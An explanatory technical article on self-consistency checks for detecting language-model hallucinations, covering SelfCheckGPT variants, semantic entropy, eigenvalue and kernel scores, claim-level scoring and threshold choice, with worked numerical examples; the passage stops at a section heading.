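# Self-consistency checking as a hallucination detector for language models, and the access to the model it requires

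## What is a self-consistency check, and why might agreement indicate truth?

A self-consistency check looks for false statements in a language model's text, using the model itself as the only source of evidence. The person running it sends the model the same prompt several more times, compares the new answers with the first one, and treats the claims that keep changing as probably invented. The method is appealing mainly because it needs no encyclopaedia, search engine or human fact-checker. Much of the disagreement about it is over what kind of access to the model is enough.

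A self-consistency check looks for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that the model presents as fact. Suppose someone asks for a short biography of Harold Penrith, a minor Victorian bridge engineer (the name and the answers here are made up). The model replies that he was born in Leeds in 1841 and that his chief work was a swing bridge at Goole. Asked the same question again, it gives Bristol, 1836 and a viaduct in Bengal. A third answer gives York and 1850. Each version is fluent, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. All three agree that Penrith was an engineer, but that detail was already in the question.

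Researchers call this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a hallucination whose content is arbitrary and so changes when someone repeats the question. The University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, which announced one of the best-known detection methods, uses the word this way, for models that give different answers to identical wording. If the model had answered "Leeds" every time and Leeds were wrong, that would still be a hallucination but not a confabulation, and asking again would not expose it.

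Better models still hallucinate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, runs a benchmark of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by all the responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so a model with a high rate may still get most questions right.

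Models differ a lot on this rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. The rate counts a wrong answer whether or not it would change if the question were asked again, so it doesn't show how many of these errors a self-consistency check could catch.

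### How chance enters the answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software around the model then picks one token and adds it to the text. The formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) converts the raw score zᵢ of each token i into its probability pᵢ. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

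Suppose the model is about to name Penrith's birthplace and, for simplicity, can choose from only three tokens. The table gives their rounded probabilities at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Leeds | Bristol | York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Low temperatures increase the most likely token's lead over the others, and high temperatures shrink it. At zero the formula is undefined, so by convention the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A greedy answer doesn't show how close the probabilities were, because the output is "Leeds" whether its probability was 99% or only slightly above that of the next most likely token.

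A sample is one answer drawn at random from the model's distribution of possible answers. A single sample reveals little about that distribution, but twenty give a fair picture of it. The standard set-up combines the two kinds of decoding. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), the paper that made the check widely known, generated the response under test (the answer whose claims were being checked) at temperature 0 and compared it with 20 samples drawn at temperature 1. The samples need random variation because at temperature 0 they would all be more or less the same text, apart from any unintended variation added by the serving system, and their agreement would mean nothing.

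### Lionel Messi and John Smith

Manakul and colleagues argue from how language models are trained that true claims should recur across resampled answers more often than false ones. A model learns to predict the next word over an enormous body of text, in which a famous footballer appears many times. Given the words "Lionel Messi is a", the model is therefore likely to put a high probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". Given "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability thinly over many professions because the name fits thousands of people, and whichever profession it picks is likely to be false of the John Smith in question.

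Suppose "footballer" has a probability of 90%. About 18 of 20 samples will then contain it. Now suppose ten professions are equally likely for John Smith, and the response being checked says "farmer". Only about 2 of the 20 samples will agree with it. A reader can therefore tell the peaked distribution from the flat one by comparing samples, without seeing the probabilities.

Users differ in how much of a model they can see. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the text that comes back. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and white-box access adds the weights and internal activations. Terminology varies. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use "white-box" for methods that need only token probabilities, which count as grey-box here. A grey-box user can check for flat distributions directly,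 from a single response and with almost no extra computation. Manakul and colleagues designed their check for people who can't see the token probabilities, such as ChatGPT users at the time. Repeated sampling lets them estimate those probabilities.

Sampling can also help separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to phrase it, which token probabilities combine. A flat distribution over tokens may only mean that there are many ways to phrase one fact, such as "footballer", "soccer player" or "forward". With whole answers, one can check whether they mean the same thing. Most of the technical work on the self-consistency check has gone into how to make that comparison.

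### How good is the inference?

The argument is an inference from effect to cause. If the training text consistently supports a claim, samples will tend to agree on it. So when samples agree on a claim, the training text probably supports it consistently, and claims with such support are usually true. The conclusion is only probable, and it is weaker the more often samples agree for some other reason.

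Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 70 of them true, and that 63 of the true claims and 6 of the 30 false ones stay the same across samples. A claim that stays the same is then true 63 times out of 69, or 91% of the time, a useful improvement on 70%. If 18 of the false claims stayed the same instead of 6, the figure would drop to 63 out of 81, or 78%. The check would then be a weak guide, even though the true claims were as consistent as before.

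Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers behind the Oxford method, said in the University of Oxford announcement that the method will not catch consistent mistakes. An answer can also be correct even when other samples differ from it. The question may have several true answers, one sample may mention a fact that the others leave out, or the model may reach the right answer on only some attempts.

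Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, directly tested the link between agreement and truth. For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked whether the model was calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where 70% of the samples agree, a calibrated model's majority answer is right 70% of the time. They ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

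Nearly all base models, which have had only the initial training on next-word prediction, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence, and this included the small ones. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that next-word training removes errors that are easy to correct. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it put 70% of its probability on one answer, shifting some probability away from that answer in such cases would improve its predictions, and training should produce this adjustment. This works only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. They proved parts of this explanation and conjecture the rest, with support from their experiments.

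But few people use base models. Most use post-trained models, which have been taught to follow instructions and often rewarded for preferred answers. Many of the post-trained models in the same experiments were overconfident, meaning that their samples agreed more often than their answers were right. This overconfidence widens the first gap. In one family of models derived from Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on example answers did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferences between answers damaged it badly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also cites earlier work as showing that post-training harms calibration, and examines how far the chat format is to blame.

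Step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to varied answers even when its most common answer is right. When base models reasoned through grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always correct, but it often led by a modest margin. A user who treated this disagreement as a sign of hallucination would have rejected correct answers.

Agreement can still be useful for post-trained models, because a detector needs only to rank false claims as more suspect than true ones, which it can do even when the percentages are inaccurate. Still, the connection between agreement and truth evidently depends on how developers trained the model, and sampling does not guarantee it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training for this connection by rewarding a model both for correct answers and for a pattern of agreement that tracks correctness, so that wrong answers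 do not gain from what the paper calls "spurious agreement".

### Self-consistency decoding is a different thing

Self-consistency checking is easily confused with an older technique of a similar name. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, also drew many samples from one model, but to choose an answer. Their method has the model reason through a problem along, say, 40 different paths, then takes a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

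The vote always returns a winner without flagging weak agreement, so an answer with 9 votes out of 40 looks the same as one with 39. It also needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, because nobody can count votes between two differently worded biographies. Wang and colleagues suggested that the idea could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree, and that the degree of agreement might serve as an estimate of uncertainty. The self-consistency check uses both suggestions.

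They also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole answer, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1% on the same problems, no better than a plain count. The result is encouraging for black-box users because the text alone was enough, at least for this purpose.

### Two ways to score a detector

Most of the evidence on how well such checks work uses two measures, which are easy to confuse. Both start by ranking answers by how suspicious the detector finds them. Suppose a detector gives five answers suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answers scoring 0.9 and 0.3 are wrong.

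AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.3 scores higher than only the right one at 0.1. The detector therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

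AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is calculated by working down the list from the most suspect answer. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers found so far. The first answer on the list is wrong, so precision there is 1 out of 1. The second wrong answer is fourth on the list, where precision is 2 out of 4. The average of these two precisions, 0.75, is the usual estimate of the area. Guessing would score about 0.4 on a large collection with the same mix, because two in five answers are wrong.

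The chance level of AUC-PR therefore depends on the share of wrong answers in the data. If each right answer in the example is replaced with ten copies of itself, the AUROC stays at 0.67, but the second wrong answer drops to 22nd place, the AUC-PR falls to about 0.55, and guessing would score about 0.06. A high share of wrong answers can also make a detector look better than it is. In the biographies that Manakul and colleagues collected from GPT-3, human annotators judged 1,392 of 1,908 sentences to be at least partly false, so a detector that flagged sentences at random would score 72.96 out of 100 at finding them. A score of 75 on that test would be barely better than chance.

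## How is agreement between samples turned into a score?

Checking thousands of answers automatically requires a rule that turns a set of samples into a number. Published versions of the self-consistency check differ mainly in this rule. Most derive from two designs: SelfCheckGPT, which scores each sentence of a response by how well the samples support it, and semantic entropy, which scores a question by how widely the model's answers are spread over different meanings.

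### SelfCheckGPT step by step

Manakul and colleagues split the response under test into sentences and compare each sentence with several other responses sampled with the same prompt. In most variants of the method, each comparison gives a number between 0, when the sample supports the sentence, and 1, when it does not. They average these numbers over the samples to score the sentence, then average the sentence scores to score the whole passage.

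The comparison itself is the hard part, and they tried five ways of doing it.

**BERTScore** uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its context, then measures how closely the vectors of two sentences match. For each sample, the method finds the sentence most similar to the one being checked. The score is 1 minus the average of these best similarities, so a sentence with a close counterpart in every sample scores near 0. The weakness is that contradictory sentences can also match closely. In the Penrith example, "He was born in Leeds in 1841" and "He was born in Bristol in 1836" are close counterparts because they share most of their words and the rest are of the same kind.

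**Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. One model might turn "Penrith was born in Leeds" into "Where was Penrith born?", with the options Leeds, Bristol, York and Hull. A second model answers the question using the response, then using each sample. If the answers from 15 of 20 samples differ from the response's answer, the question scores 0.75. The sentence's score is the average over its questions. The second model picks an option even when a sample never mentions a birthplace, so Manakul and colleagues use a further model to estimate whether the question can be answered from a text, and give less weight to cases where it probably can't.

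**The n-gram method** only counts words or short runs of words. It pools the samples with the response and uses the frequencies as a crude substitute for the model's token probabilities. Suppose the response and 20 samples come to 4,000 words. If "Leeds" occurs once in each of the 21 texts, its negative log-probability is ln(4,000/21), or 5.2. If it occurs only once, in the response, the figure is ln(4,000), or 8.3. A sentence's score is the average of these figures over its words or, in the version that worked better, the highest of them. Unlike the other scores, this one can exceed 1.

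Word counts don't distinguish an unusual fact from an unusual word. If the response has "erected" where every sample has "built", that looks as suspicious as "Leeds" where the samples have "Bristol". *SelfCheck-Eval* reduces the problem by adding together the frequencies of words whose vectors are nearly identical. Plain word counts are still used as a low-compute baseline. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) rescales the word-count score to run from 0 to 1 and reverses it, so that a high score means consistency.

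**The entailment classifier** is a smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). It reads a whole sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. From its raw scores for entailment, zₑ, and for contradiction, z_c, Manakul and colleagues compute

P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c))

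where rᵢ is the i-th sentence of the response. The sentence's score is the average over the samples:

score(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

The classifier produces a third raw score, for neutral, and the formula discards it.

**Prompting a model** is the most direct method. A language model receives one sample as context, together with the sentence, and has to answer Yes or No to the question whether the context supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, No as 1, and anything else, labelled N/A, as 0.5. If xᵢⁿ is the value for sentence i and sample n, then

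score(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢⁿ

In early trials, GPT-3 answered Yes or No 98% of the time, while a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA could not do the task. The judging model can differ from the one that wrote the response. Manakul and colleagues had both GPT-3 and the newer ChatGPT judge text that GPT-3 had written.

Suppose the sentence is "Penrith was born in Leeds in 1841" and the judgements on five samples are Yes, No, No, N/A and No. The score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7. This means that roughly 70% of the samples failed to support the sentence, not that it has a 70% chance of being false. How often sentences with this score are false depends on the model and the subject. If the N/A were left out instead of counting as a half, the score would be 3/4, or 0.75.

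### When a sample is silent

Biographies differ in what they include, so many samples will neither support nor contradict a given sentence. Published scoring rules treat such samples very differently. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the classifier's probabilities for entailment (pₑ) and contradiction (p_c). The table applies them to three made-up samples, with scores reversed where necessary so that a higher number means the sentence is more suspect.

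| Sample | pₑ | Neutral | p_c | 1 − pₑ | p_c | p_c / (pₑ + p_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Leeds, 1841 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gives Bristol, 1836 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Doesn't mention his birth | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The rules agree on the samples that mention Penrith's birth. For the sample that doesn't mention it, 1 − pₑ gives almost total disagreement, while p_c gives almost total agreement. The last column uses SelfCheckGPT's formula, which gives the same result from raw scores or from probabilities. Its score of 0.60 for that sample comes from pₑ = 0.02 and p_c = 0.03. If those two values were swapped, the score would be 0.40, even though the classifier's probability for neutral would be the same.

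A sample that doesn't mention a claim can be treated as neutral or as evidence against it, and there are reasons for both. A biography that leaves out someone's birthplace is no evidence that the birthplace is wrong. But if the response says Penrith's chief work was a swing bridge at Goole and none of 20 samples mentions it, the bridge is probably an invention. The prompting variant of SelfCheckGPT tends to count silence against the sentence, because a model judges whether each sample *supports* the sentence, and the natural answer for a silent sample is No. Two variants of the same method can therefore score the same sentence quite differently because the samples covered other parts of the person's life.

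### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores the particular response a user received. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) call this kind of measure confidence in an answer, as distinct from uncertainty about the question. If seven of ten answers are "Leeds" and one is "York", the model's uncertainty about Penrith's birthplace is the same whichever answer the user got, but confidence should be high for "Leeds" and low for "York". SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant compares the response with each sample but not the samples with each other, which is why *LUQ* (2024) classes it as mainly a measure of confidence.

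*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy as a measure of uncertainty, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. In the simplest case, a question with a short answer, the user draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups.

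Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities pᵢ it equals −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, in units called nats. It is 0 when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is highest when all are equally likely. Kuhn and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of France?" to show why grouping answers by meaning matters. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

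Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. "Penrith was born in Leeds" entails "Penrith was born in England", but not the reverse, so these answers belong in different groups. The comparison has to include the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing by itself but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers a question about France's capital. Farquhar and colleagues tested a trained classifier and general-purpose language models for judging entailment, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers. To save work, the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

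Now suppose that ten answers about Penrith's birthplace fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. Counting answers gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. The maximum grows with the number of answers, so raw values from ten answers and from twenty aren't on the same scale. Bouchard and Chauhan correct for this by dividing the entropy by its maximum, then subtract the result from 1 to get a confidence between 0 and 1. For the ten answers here, the confidence is 1 − 0.80/2.30 = 0.65.

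#### With token probabilities and without

The calculation for Penrith used the discrete version of semantic entropy, in which a group's probability is its share of the answers. The original version uses the model's token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that express it.

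Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them up, which they say has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. With this correction, the sums for the groups can exceed 1. Suppose the ten answers about Penrith are all worded differently, and that after the correction each of the seven "Leeds" answers has a probability of 0.8, the two "Bristol" answers 0.4 each and the "York" answer 0.3. The groups then sum to 5.6, 0.8 and 0.3. Dividing by the total of 6.7 gives 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04, and an entropy of 0.54 nats. The discrete version gave 0.80 for the same ten answers because it ignores how probable each one was.

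Both figures only estimate the entropy of the model's distribution, since they come from just ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the discrete version approaches the one that uses token probabilities as the number of samples grows, and they found that the two performed similarly. They used the discrete version for GPT-4 because its token probabilities weren't available at the time.

Results labelled "semantic entropy" may also come from different formulas. The estimator in Kuhn and colleagues' paper averages −ln p over the groups, where p is a group's probability, and gives every group the same weight. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that this would be correct only if the groups had been drawn at random according to their probabilities, which they are not. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the unweighted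 average is (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20 nats, nearly four times the true entropy of 0.33. The 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues removes the problem by multiplying each term by the group's probability.

#### Where the grouping goes wrong

Errors in grouping the answers lead to errors in the score. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One of the printed samples gives 1998 and the other two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the strict rule put them in different groups and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. For longer texts, the same researchers used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would have merged the two dates, but it would also merge "Leeds" with "England", which the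 user may not want.

Entailment judgements can also be inconsistent with each other. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should mean the same as C, but Lin and colleagues point out that a classifier's judgements are not guaranteed to follow this rule. Suppose the classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the algorithm processes the answers in the order A, B, C, it compares C only with A and produces two groups, with an entropy of 0.64. If it processes B first, A and C both join B's group, and the entropy is 0.

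Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their classifier judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, where the questions concern a given passage. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a human rater's groupings with those produced by three methods, which used entailment judged by a language model, entailment judged by a classifier, and the distance between the answers' vectors. All three came about equally close to the human grouping, but none matched it fully. Grouping by distance has the advantage of needing no entailment judgements. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses it in a complete score, grouping answers by their vectors and then calculating entropy from token probabilities.

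### Many scores from one matrix

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, showed that most of these scores have a common form. They start with m answers to one question and an m-by-m matrix that records, for every ordered pair, how strongly the first answer entails the second, as a number from 0 to 1. Each score then reduces the matrix to a single number. Discrete semantic entropy, for example, rounds the entries to 0 or 1, uses them to group the answers, and computes the entropy of the groups. Only the version of semantic entropy that uses token probabilities needs information from outside the matrix.

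The simplest summary is the mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average of the entries. In the ideal case, answers in the same group entail each other fully and answers in different groups don't entail each other at all. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 then fill 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 of the 100 entries with ones, so the mean pairwise distance is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. This is the chance that two answers picked at random from the ten, with repeats allowed, mean different things.

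The average includes the diagonal, where each answer is paired with itself, so ten completely different answers score 0.90 rather than 1. Leaving the diagonal out would raise the 0.46 to 0.51. Either choice is reasonable, but a threshold chosen for one can't be reused for the other.

The next table shows four ways ten answers might divide, again assuming ideal entailment judgements. The last column is a score based on eigenvalues.

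| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Mean pairwise distance | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 3 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 10 |

The scores rank the extremes the same way but differ on the cases between them. The 7, 2, 1 split is more suspicious than the even split by semantic entropy, but less suspicious by mean pairwise distance. If the question has only one right answer, an answer picked at random from the even split is right at most half the time, while one from the 7, 2, 1 split may be right 70% of the time. By that reasoning, mean pairwise distance ranks these two splits better, although the matrix doesn't show whether the largest group is the right one.

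Averaging a single row of the matrix gives a measure of confidence, in Lin and colleagues' sense, in the corresponding answer. The average is 0.7 for one of the "Leeds" answers and 0.1 for the "York" answer. These measures use the same comparisons as the measures of uncertainty.

#### What eigenvalue and kernel scores add

Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision on whether each pair means the same thing, though meanings can overlap. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking which city Zeus was the patron god of, where the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are different but related. They use an eigenvalue score that counts meanings but need not be a whole number.

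The score is computed from a network in which each answer is a point and the strength of the link between two answers, w, is the average of the two entailment values for that pair. If W is the matrix of these strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the normalised Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). The score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the network. When every link is either 0 or 1, these pieces are the groups, and the score equals the number of groups.

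With only two answers, the score is 2/(1 + w), provided that each answer fully entails itself. It is 2 when the answers have nothing in common, 1 when they mean the same, and 1.33 when w is 0.5. When the links are all-or-nothing, the score doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 score 3, and so do groups of 4, 3 and 3, although the model's answers are clearly more consistent in the first case. *Position* (2026) describes the eigenvalue score as an implicit form of clustering, in which the small eigenvalues take the place of the groups.

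Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, wanted a score that depends on both the size of the groups and the distance between them. They object that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being as different as "apple" and "house". Their method replaces the groups with a kernel, a matrix of graded similarities scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and computes the entropy of the kernel's eigenvalues.

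Semantic entropy is a special case of this score. For the ten answers about Penrith, the matrix has 1/10 wherever two answers mean the same and 0 elsewhere. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.80. Graded similarities lower the score when answers are close in meaning. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56, compared with 0.69 if they were unrelated. Nikitin and colleagues derive the similarities from the entailment network using a formula modelled on the spread of heat, so two answers also count as similar if they are linked through others. The user has to choose how far the heat spreads, and too high a setting makes nearly all answers look alike.

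Another score of this kind, described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), uses the eigenvectors to give each answer a position in space, and rises when some answers lie far from the rest. But all these scores summarise the same comparisons, which limits how much a better formula can add. Xue and colleagues found that the best existing scores already came close to the performance of a neural network trained on the matrix. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) suggests computing several scores and combining them, since each takes almost no extra computation once the comparisons have been made.

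### Scoring single claims

Errors are hard to locate when whole sentences are scored, because a sample can support one claim in a sentence and contradict another. "Harold Penrith, born in Leeds in 1841, was an engineer" contains at least three claims. If a sample gives "Leeds, 1840", it supports the birthplace and contradicts the year, but a prompted judge has to give one answer for the whole sentence.

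Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, break the response into triples, each made up of two things and a relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model first lists the people, places and other entities in the response, then the relations, and then the triples in each sentence. The simplest of their scores extracts triples from every sample too, and is the share of samples in which the triple is missing:

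score(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / (number of samples)

Counting works only if the same fact always produces the same triple. Otherwise "born in" in one text and "birthplace" in another would count as disagreement. Sawczyn and colleagues therefore make the model reuse the entities and relations from the response when it extracts triples from the samples. They also tried two versions that don't need an exact match. In these, a language model checks whether the fact is supported by the sample's triples or, in the second version, by the sample's text. Both score facts the way SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant scores sentences, except that they leave out invalid replies.

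Suppose all 20 samples include the claim that Penrith was an engineer, 6 include the claim that he was born in Leeds, and 2 include the claim that he was born in 1841. The three facts score 0, 0.7 and 0.9, the share of samples that lack each one. The sentence's score can be the mean of these, 0.53, or the maximum, 0.9. The mean roughly measures how much of the sentence is in doubt, while the maximum is high if any fact in it is. The maximum did better in tests, as one would expect when a single false fact makes a sentence count as false. If the model extracts no facts from a sentence, the sentence scores 0.5.

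Semantic entropy needs more rearrangement to work on long texts. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography and comparing the results, but one attempt might describe the subject's family and the next the subject's profession. The variation would then reflect the order in which the model presents facts and not its uncertainty about them. Their solution is to work backwards from each claim to questions that it might answer:

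1. A language model splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The user computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

With four items per question, the entropy can take only five values: 0 if all agree, 0.56 for a 3–1 split, 0.69 for 2–2, 1.04 for 2–1–1 and 1.39 if all differ. Averaging over six questions makes the final score less coarse. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum if more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". They report that the main source of errors was how the questions were written, because some did not address the point of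 the claim.

Instead of resampling the original prompt, this version gives the model new, narrower questions that its first answer helped to shape, along with the text that came before the claim. The question-writer has instructions not to reveal the facts in the claim.

Bouchard and colleagues put such methods into a common framework based on how they split the response, score each piece, and combine the scores. Some methods also split the samples and match each claim with its closest counterpart in each sample. Others gather the claims from all the responses into a network and score each claim by how central it is. The simplest method averages the probability that each sample entails the claim. In their comparison, it did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods.

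Another method compares whole answers by the claims they share. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) defines the agreement between two answers as the number of claims found in both divided by the number found in at least one. If two biographies make six claims each and share four, they contain eight different claims in total, so their agreement is 4/8, or 0.5. A claim that appears in only one answer lowers the score, even if it is true.

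All these scores assess claims separately, but a model generates each one based partly on those before it. If it has invented a birthplace in Leeds, it may go on to invent a school there. *IUQ* (2026) takes the share of samples that entail a claim and adjusts it for how unfaithful the earlier claims in the same response appear to be.

### From a score to a decision

To act on a score, a user needs a threshold. Bouchard and Chauhan flag a response as a likely hallucination if its confidence score falls below a value τ. With a suspicion score, the user instead flags responses that score above the threshold. The user can then block a flagged response or send it to a person for checking, which uses the checker's time better than reading responses picked at random.

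Although the check itself needs no reference answers, choosing the threshold properly requires some answers already graded as right or wrong. Users who describe the method as needing no outside resources tend to forget this. Bouchard and Chauhan try a range of thresholds on one part of the graded answers, keep the one with the highest F1 score, and measure performance on the rest. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

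Thresholds don't carry over from one method to another. On the same set of GPT-3 biographies, Sawczyn and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.3 for one of their fact scores and 0.75 for SelfCheckGPT's prompting variant. That variant gave Penrith's sentence a score of 0.7, so the 0.75 threshold would not have flagged it. Both thresholds also make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the data had no separate portion for tuning and Sawczyn and colleagues chose them on the same biographies they went on to correct. They call tuning on such data methodologically incorrect.

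The default metric, F1, may not reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. If missing a false claim is nine times as bad as checking a true one unnecessarily, a claim is worth checking whenever its chance of being false is above 1 in 10. A self-consistency score can't be used directly in this rule, because a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the claim is false. The user first has to measure, on graded examples, how often claims with a given score are false, and repeat this when the model or the type of question changes.

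For questions with a single answer, the system can also decline to answer when the score is too high. Farquhar and colleagues measure the benefit with rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the questions left after the system refuses the most uncertain ones. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but only 5 of the 20 with the highest entropy. Refusing those 20 leaves 55 correct out of 80, which raises accuracy from 60% to 69% but also withholds five correct answers from the user. For long texts, the system can instead drop the doubtful claims and keep the rest, which Bouchard and colleagues call uncertainty-aware decoding.

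A single threshold forces a decision even on borderline cases, so Xue and colleagues use two. The system accepts an answer if its mean pairwise distance is below the lower threshold and flags it if the distance is above the upper one. For answers in between, it samples a second model, the verifier, and bases the decision on how well the two models' answers agree.

Users also need graded examples to confirm that higher scores indicate hallucination. Cherif tested six detection methods on small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three of them, including semantic entropy, gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to incorrect ones. With those methods, a user who had copied a threshold from a paper on larger models would have flagged mostly correct answers and accepted the incorrect ones.

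## How well does the check find false claims, and at what cost?

In tests on question answering, self-consistency checks mostly score an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.8. This is clearly better than guessing, which would score 0.5, but the checks still miss many errors, and on some tasks their score drops almost to 0.5. Checking each answer requires generating several extra responses and comparing them.

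### The GPT-3 biographies

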